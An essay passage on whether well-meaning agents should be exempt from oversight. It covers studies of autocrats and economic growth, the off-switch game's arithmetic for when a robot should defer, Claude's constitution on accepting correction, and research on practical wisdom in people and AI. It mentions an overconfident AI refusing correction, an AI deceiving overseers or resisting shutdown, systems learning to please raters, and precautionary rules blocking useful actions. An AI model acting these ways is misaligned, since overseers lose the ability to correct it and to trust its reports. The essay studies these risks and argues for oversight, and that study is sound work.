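The main difficulty is that a recession can bring down a government, so a change of leader may result from slow growth instead of causing it. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, avoided this by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which would make a country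 about a third richer after twenty years. The effect appeared in autocracies but not in democracies, and it seemed larger where the autocrat faced fewer constraints.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, used a different test, shuffling the order in which each country's leaders had served and checking whether the real order explained growth better than the shuffled ones. It did, especially outside democracies. Both studies show that autocrats make a difference, which could be for better or worse.

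Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects*, tested whether autocrats help or harm economic growth. They used data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 and attributed all growth during each autocrat's rule to that autocrat. They counted the autocrats whose countries grew significantly faster or slower than average. If autocrats had no effect on growth, about 2.5% would still appear significantly good by chance, and another 2.5% significantly bad. The study found that 3.3% appeared good, which is not significantly more than chance would produce (p = 0.24), and 6.8% appeared bad, which is significantly more.

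Growth under the apparently good autocrats was also no faster than in the years before they took power, so they seem to have inherited their success. Growth did fall after the bad ones arrived. This is evidence against trusting unchecked rulers in general, but it doesn't rule out that a few autocrats helped, because growth is so erratic that a test like this could easily miss them.

In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to identify individual good and bad leaders. They compared growth under each leader with growth in the same region and under other leaders of the same country, then shrank the result towards zero to allow for luck. On average, an extra percentage point of growth during a leader's time in office raised the estimate of that leader's contribution by only 0.17 percentage points. Assuming that no leader had any effect would have been more accurate than judging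 leaders by raw growth rates.

Easterly and Pennings studied 646 leaders who served at least three years and could not distinguish the contributions to growth of 602 of them from zero. Lee was among the 26 whose contributions were clearly positive, but 11 of the 26 were democratic leaders, who made up only 27% of all the leaders. Autocrats' contributions seemed to vary more, but growth in autocracies was also much noisier, which made it harder to tell which leaders had helped. The published version, *Leader value added* (2025), reaches much the same conclusions.

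A country that removes the checks on its ruler is therefore taking a gamble, and even afterwards it can seldom tell whether the ruler was good. These studies also measure only economic growth, mostly within one ruler's time in office. Easterly and Pennings note that autocracies may exaggerate their growth figures.

None of the studies observed anyone's motives. A selfish ruler who owns much of the economy has a reason to make it grow, and Rizio and Skali point out that such a ruler looks the same in the data as a benevolent one. They regard their count of successful autocrats as an upper limit on how many were benevolent. That limit applies only to benevolent autocrats who succeeded, because a ruler who sincerely wanted growth but caused a famine would be among the failures.

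The same problem affects anyone who has to decide whom to trust with power. A rule that exempts benevolent agents from oversight would also exempt any agent that could pass as benevolent. Even an agent that knows its motives are good can't expect others to take its word.

### The off-switch game

An agent with good motives can also have reasons of its own to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

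Suppose a robot is considering an act that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4, or 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to an overseer who always recognises a bad act, the act goes ahead exactly when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information, which is also why waiting for a study is valuable.

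They also note that an off switch can be useful even if the robot knows exactly what the person wants, since the person may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't. A benevolent agent with sound values but limited knowledge is in the same position as that robot.

Real overseers sometimes block a good act or allow a bad one. If the overseer makes each mistake with probability e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This is more than the 2 the robot gets by acting alone only if e is below 40%. The table shows how this limit changes with the robot's confidence.

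| Chance that the act is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Deferring pays if the overseer errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer only to an overseer who is wrong less often than the robot would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. But if the possible loss is larger than the gain, deferring can be better even when the overseer is much less reliable than the robot. For example, if the robot gives an action a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, deferring is better as long as the overseer errs less than about 34% of the time.

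Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider an overseer whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. This assumption is reasonable for a person watching a robot about to drive into a wall, but less so for long-run choices, because the overseer may not know that the stakes are high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error.

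*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a robot and a person each know something the other doesn't, it can be best for the robot to act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational. The paper also finds that giving the person more information can make the robot defer less. But it confirms that if the person knows everything the robot knows, the robot can always defer without loss.

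These results all depend on the robot having the right amount of confidence. Suppose the robot in the first example is 99% sure that the act is good, but the true chance is 60%. It will refuse to defer to an overseer who errs 10% of the time, even though deferring is worth 5 and acting alone is worth only 2. An agent that decides case by case whether to accept correction will therefore tend to refuse it when it is most overconfident. This is a reason to commit in advance to accepting correction.

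### Claude's constitution

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, takes roughly this approach. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a document about the character and behaviour it wants the model to have. Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to have good values and sound judgement. But it adds that its training methods are imperfect, so any version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs, possibly without knowing it.

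During the current period of AI development, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, generally above its wider ethical judgements. Claude may still disagree with instructions and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or try to escape being shut down.

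Anthropic accepts that this rule could forbid resistance in cases where resisting would be right. But it argues that people can't yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to identify those cases. It wants people to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they have, even when Claude has better evidence. It also describes good values and acceptance of correction as insurance for each other. People can still correct Claude if training fails to give it good values, and if training fails to make it accept correction, its values may still prevent harm.

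The constitution also notes that all copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so their mistakes are highly correlated. In terms of the jury theorem, a million copies that agree may provide little more evidence than a single copy.

One objection is that deference is only as good as the people deferred to. An overseer who blocks every good act and allows every bad one gives the robot in the first example an expected value of −4, which is worse than doing nothing. Anthropic writes that its authority over Claude comes from current laws and norms that make it responsible for the model, not from any special wisdom. It also says that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

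The constitution gives Claude some protection against bad overseers. Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and should stop helping if someone steals its weights. Allowing refusal but not deception is sensible, because an agent that wrongly refuses usually leaves others free to do the task, while one that wrongly deceives its overseers prevents them from finding the mistake. But refusal can't stop overseers who have other means of doing harm, and it doesn't help when Claude and its overseers make the same mistake.

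More overseers can help if their errors are independent. In the first example, deferring to one overseer who errs 20% of the time is worth 4. A majority of three independent overseers with that error rate errs about 10% of the time, which raises the value to almost 5. Three managers at one company who have read the same report may add much less, because they could make the same mistakes.

For long-run choices, overseers may be no better than the agent at predicting what will happen, but they can still be useful if they can stop an act after it has begun. Suppose an act has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm, and nobody can tell in advance which it will do. Its expected value is 2. If everyone can tell once a tenth of the effects have appeared, and the overseers can still stop the act then, its expected value rises to (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 1), or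 5.6. This works only if the harm appears early, and in the arsenic poisoning in Bangladesh it did not.

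## What does wisdom add to good intentions?

Good overseers can stop some mistakes, but an agent still has to decide what to propose, whom to ask and how much to trust the answers. Philosophers call good judgement in such matters practical wisdom. An agent can have good intentions without practical wisdom, and people have disagreed since ancient Greece about how much such intentions are worth.

### Natural virtue and full virtue

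In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that people seem to be just, brave or self-controlled from birth. Children and wild animals have such dispositions too, but without reason the dispositions are harmful. He compared someone who has only these natural virtues to a strong body that stumbles badly because it cannot see. When a person gains understanding, the disposition stays much the same but becomes virtue in the strict sense.

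*Uneasy Virtue* (Driver, 2001) illustrates this with natural generosity, which leads people to give even to those who should not receive. A naturally generous man might lend money to every friend who asks and end up paying for one friend's gambling. Aristotle's comparison also suggests that the harm grows with the agent's strength, so a generous government can do much more damage than a generous person with little money.

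Aristotle thought virtue sets the right goal and practical wisdom finds the actions that lead to it. He thought nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, or practically wise without being good. On this view a fully benevolent agent is wise by definition, so it is more useful to ask what wisdom consists of and whether an agent with good aims can acquire it.

Part of wisdom is seeing what matters in a particular case. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Driver quotes, considers general rules too crude for this because a situation can have features that nobody had encountered when the rules were made. The standard water tests that missed the arsenic in Bangladesh followed a rule of this kind.

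A wise person is also good at judging how to achieve their aims, which involves gathering the relevant facts, comparing alternatives and reaching a decision. The better mayors in Dörner's simulated town did this when they worked out what their vague aims meant in practice.

The idea of knowing one's limits owes more to Socrates, who questioned people until it was clear that they didn't know what they claimed to know. But humility isn't enough, since someone can admit to knowing nothing and still choose badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* finds theories that equate wisdom with humility unpromising. It suggests that wise people are confident without being arrogant, and tolerate uncertainty.

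### Foot and Driver on what virtue requires

The philosopher Philippa Foot wrote in her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978) that wisdom has two parts: knowing the means to certain good ends, and knowing how much particular ends are worth. She did not think this took unusual intelligence, since some people who are neither clever nor well informed still make good decisions and know "what's what".

Foot held that we mostly judge people's virtue by their intentions, with an exception for ignorance they could have avoided. If a man says he cares about his elderly father but never bothers to find out what his father's pills are for, we doubt how much he cares. The delay in testing Bangladesh's wells after the first poisonings in West Bengal was a failing of the same kind. Foot's exception doesn't cover ignorance that no effort could remove, which is most of what an agent faces when it looks centuries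 ahead. The wisdom she thought ordinary people could attain mainly concerns matters such as friendship, work and bringing up children, where they have plenty of experience.

Philippa Foot thought that other virtues limit benevolence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes her case of a driver who can save five people from the tide only by running over and killing someone else. Foot held that the driver must not do it, and that people are no less charitable when only justice limits their charity. An agent that accepts such limits can rule out some terrible plans without working out their distant effects.

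Driver argues that some virtues depend on ignorance, so virtue does not always require knowledge. She thinks modest people underestimate their own worth, and people with what she calls blind charity see others' good qualities but not their defects. She therefore defines a virtue as a character trait that systematically produces good consequences, whether or not the person understands why. Critics reply that a modest person may know exactly how good they are but not dwell on it.

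Even if Driver is right about modesty, her definition of virtue is hard to apply over long periods. If all consequences count, nobody can be sure that honesty is a virtue, because nobody knows what it will have led to by the year 2500. She could count only consequences in ordinary circumstances, but then a trait could be a virtue and still be a poor guide to unusual choices.

Driver mostly accepts that last point. She argues that any settled disposition is already reliable, and that practical wisdom adds flexibility. Someone without practical wisdom might not know what to do in an unusual situation but still be generous, just as a fishing rod is resilient even though a steamroller would break it. This is a fair account of everyday generosity, but an agent making long-run choices is often in an unusual situation, so it needs flexibility more than most people do.

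### How psychologists study wisdom

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve. Calculation can fail because the possible outcomes are too many or too strange to list, because the process that produces them keeps changing, or because the choice alters what the chooser wants. Long-run choices often have all three problems.

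People handle such problems partly with rules of thumb, but the rules conflict. "Look before you leap" favours waiting for the study of the dam, while "he who hesitates is lost" favours building at once. Johnson and colleagues argue that wisdom is mostly a matter of managing such rules, which takes metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. A wise person looks for the information needed to apply a rule, chooses between rules that disagree, and checks whether the result makes sense.

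In 2020 the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues published a "common wisdom model", based partly on a survey of wisdom researchers. It has a moral half and a metacognitive half, which Johnson and colleagues summarise as follows:

| Moral grounding | Sound metacognition |
|---|---|
| Balancing one's own interests with other people's | Considering the context |
| Pursuing the truth | Taking several perspectives |
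| Aiming at the common good | Accounting for short-term and long-term effects |
| | Thinking reflectively |
| | Knowing the limits of one's knowledge |

A benevolent agent already has most of the left-hand column, so what wisdom can add is mainly on the right.

To measure wise reasoning, researchers usually describe a social conflict, such as a quarrel between relatives, and ask people how it might develop or what those involved should do. Raters then score the answers on criteria fixed in advance. They give high scores to people who ask what each relative wants, mention that circumstances might change and admit to not knowing the whole story, and low scores to people who only say "they should sell the house."

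People can learn to score higher on measures of wise reasoning. In *Training for Wisdom* (2021), Grossmann and colleagues reported two experiments with 555 adults, some of whom kept a diary for up to a month. The researchers asked the training group to write about their own experiences in the third person, because people often think more wisely about a friend's problems than about their own. The training group's reasoning about conflicts in their own lives improved more than that of the comparison groups.

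These scores measure features of reasoning. They don't show whether the siblings were still speaking ten years later. Somebody could consider every perspective and still give disastrous advice. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that people who reason wisely are more cooperative, but that evidence concerns behaviour over short periods.

A different kind of training has measurably improved forecasts. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues reported on four years of forecasting tournaments in which the organisers randomly assigned some participants to a lesson of less than an hour on probability and common biases. The lesson improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%, which would lower a score of 0.20 to between about 0.178 and 0.188. That is a good result for such a short lesson, but most of the questions closed within a year.

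### Learning without feedback

Aristotle noticed that young people can excel at geometry but not become practically wise, because practical wisdom deals with particular cases, which people learn only through long experience. This is a problem for choices about the next few centuries, since nobody has long experience of how such choices turn out.

Psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to settle their differences and agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain stable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor sign that the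 conditions hold.

An anaesthetist usually sees within minutes how a patient responds to a drug. A radiologist may never hear whether a suspicious shadow on a scan was a tumour, and so has less chance to learn from mistakes. A donor of bed nets has much less chance than the radiologist if the effects that matter take three hundred years to appear, because no case would be completed within a forty-year career. Even someone who lived for a thousand years would see only a few completed cases, and the cues from the first might no longer apply by the third.

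People can also learn without feedback, however. The experts who had some success in forecasting nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead can't have practised on many earlier 25-year forecasts, and may have relied on knowing how bombs are built. If so, knowledge of causes can partly replace practice, at least where the causes are stable and well understood. Those conditions don't seem to hold for predicting how a larger population would affect a country's politics in 2300.

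### Which parts of wisdom carry over?

An agent can practise some of the skills that long-run choices require, even though it can't practise the choices themselves. One of these skills is calibration, which means having the right amount of confidence. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

Calibration can improve a decision without improving foresight. For example, the dam's planner gains 10 by building now instead of waiting a year, but loses 100 if the ecosystem then collapses. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that the ecosystem will cope. Building now is then worth 50, and waiting for the study is worth 70. A planner who is 95% sure will value building at 100 and waiting at 95, and will build. A calibrated planner knows no more about the valley but will wait, and will do better by 20 on average.

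But good calibration on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Someone can learn how often they are wrong about next year's elections without learning how often they are wrong about the next century. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to the long-range estimates they gave. A cautious agent can respond by moving its long-range credences closer together, but if it assigns 50% to everything, it will avoid overconfidence and still not know which option to choose.

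Seeking criticism carries over better, because a critic can find many faults in an argument without waiting for the outcome. When a reader showed Thornley that his practical test for ruling out options didn't work, neither of them needed to know anything about the far future. An agent can also criticise its own plan. Johnson and colleagues describe a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost the election and considers what might have caused the loss. Klein recommends a similar exercise, the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and each member writes down why. Neither exercise will reveal a danger that nobody involved can imagine.

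Asking for criticism also doesn't help someone who dismisses it. Driver mentions an objection to Aristotle from the philosopher J. B. Schneewind. If a wise person sees moral matters correctly, anyone who disagrees must have some moral defect, which makes it hard to respect opponents or look for common ground. An agent that considers itself wise could reason this way about every critic. Mao received unsolicited advice about sparrows, but it made no difference until the damage was done.

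The third skill is noticing that a situation is unfamiliar. Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon after because the real fire was in the basement. He hadn't known that the house had a basement, but he had noticed that something didn't fit.

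He could notice this because he had seen many normal kitchen fires. An agent choosing a path for a civilisation has no normal cases to compare it with, so either nothing or everything will seem odd. But the agent can still ask which past cases its plan relies on and how the present one differs. Promoters of tubewells could have noticed that millions of people were about to drink water from sediment that few had drunk from before. They could not have inferred from this that the water contained arsenic, but it was a reason to test for more than germs.

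All three skills mainly help an agent recognise when it doesn't know enough. They are most useful when the agent can then wait, run a trial or choose something reversible. They are much less useful to the donor, because waiting won't reveal the nets' long-run effects in time.

### Wise machines

In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Samuel Johnson, who was lead author on *Imagining and building wise machines*, says that AI increasingly resembles a child genius. He says we wouldn't give a toddler the nuclear codes, even if that toddler were the smartest person in the world. Aristotle's image of a strong body without sight expresses much the same idea.

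Johnson and colleagues think AI systems have many methods for solving problems but manage those methods poorly. For example, the systems may invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or misjudge the strength of their evidence. Much of the research Johnson and colleagues cite dates from 2024 and 2025. This weakness has probably shrunk since then, because AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on short-range questions, which would be hard to do with badly calibrated probabilities.

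They propose giving AI systems good strategies for reasoning instead of trying to give them the right values. People disagree about values, and fixing today's values in powerful machines could prevent moral progress. One such strategy is a bias towards inaction, where an AI doesn't take actions that might be harmful by any of several conflicting human standards.

This default is sensible for an AI that can delete files or send money, but like other precautionary rules it can do harm by blocking useful actions. Johnson and colleagues accept that an AI would need metacognition to apply the rule properly, because it must understand the conflicting standards and avoid overconfidence. The rule therefore can't replace good judgement about when to follow it.

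Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee good aims. An AI could be humble, flexible and attentive to every perspective while working for a dictator. Johnson and colleagues hope that wise machines would care about the common good, as wise people tend to. But they also suggest that people may do so because cooperation usually benefits someone who has a reputation to protect and will meet the same partners again. An AI might not be in that position.

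It is also hard to tell whether a machine is wise. Developers usually train AI by rating its answers, so a system can learn to please a human judge without reasoning well. Johnson and colleagues suggest rewarding a system only when it gives both a good answer and the right strategy for reaching it. They concede that no advance test can replace real-world experience, so they conclude that society should introduce such systems slowly. A slow introduction would provide the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe, but only about effects that appear during the rollout.

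### Questions that no test can settle

DiGiovanni, whose unawareness argument concerns human altruists, has described a related problem for AI. An AI that means well and outperforms people at everything its developers can test might still make an irreversible mistake, because some of its decisions would depend on questions for which there is no test.

His main example is acausal trade, a speculative form of cooperation between agents that can never communicate, in which each acts on its beliefs about how the other reasons. In a dialogue he wrote, two copies of a well-meaning AI discuss whether to try it. The first has a credence of 0.213 that certain distant AIs make decisions in a similar way to itself. The second asks why it trusts the principles that led to this number, and the first answers that they have worked well in the past. The second objects that the AI uses principles like these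 to decide what counts as working. They consider consulting an idealised version of their developers' views from 2030, but neither can say what "idealised" means.

DiGiovanni uses the term "wisdom concepts" for ideas that affect what it means for a decision to be a catastrophic mistake, and where nobody can clearly verify which view is correct. His examples include what makes a belief rational, how to allow for possibilities one hasn't thought of, and what to do when unsure which theory of rational choice is right.

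Whether to use exact credences or credal sets is one of these questions. An AI considering a permanent change to a country's institutions might favour the change under one method and find no justification for preferring it under the other. The AI could not settle which method to use by collecting more data, because both can accommodate the same data.

An AI can also commit itself too early. DiGiovanni imagines one that promises to do whatever the wisest version of itself would have wanted, and defines "wisest" using its current method of assigning probabilities. The promise binds the AI to that method even if it later decides the method was wrong.

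An obvious reply is that people needn't work on these questions now. More capable AI systems will be better at philosophy, as at everything else, so we can make sure they mean well and leave the rest to them. Many of the decisions are not urgent, and an hour of human work on acausal trade today might achieve less than an advanced AI could in a second.

DiGiovanni answers that the first systems to take over this work need a good starting point, because their attitudes will shape what their successors think. Developers can observe that an AI doesn't try to seize power and does well on problems with checkable answers, but this doesn't show that it will approach uncheckable questions in a way that people would endorse after careful thought. If it starts with bad assumptions, further reflection may only build on them.

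He considers giving the questions to many simulated humans instead, but sees similar problems. Somebody would have to choose which humans to simulate, and competition between groups could favour views that help a group win, rather than views that are well reasoned. He leaves open how much of the work people should do in advance.

This is a good argument against assuming that capable successors will sort everything out, but a weaker one for relying on what people think today. Nobody can verify our starting assumptions either, and we are slower at finding contradictions in them. People could still do useful work now without answering the questions, such as listing the assumptions an AI is likely to inherit and making sure it can revise them.

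An AI could also put off irreversible steps while it thinks, as supporters of the long reflection want humanity to do. But it would need a way to decide when it had thought enough. It could stop when its views no longer changed, but views can stop changing because the AI keeps returning to the same mistake. Human overseers could insist on approving the final step, but they would also have no test for whether the AI had thought enough.
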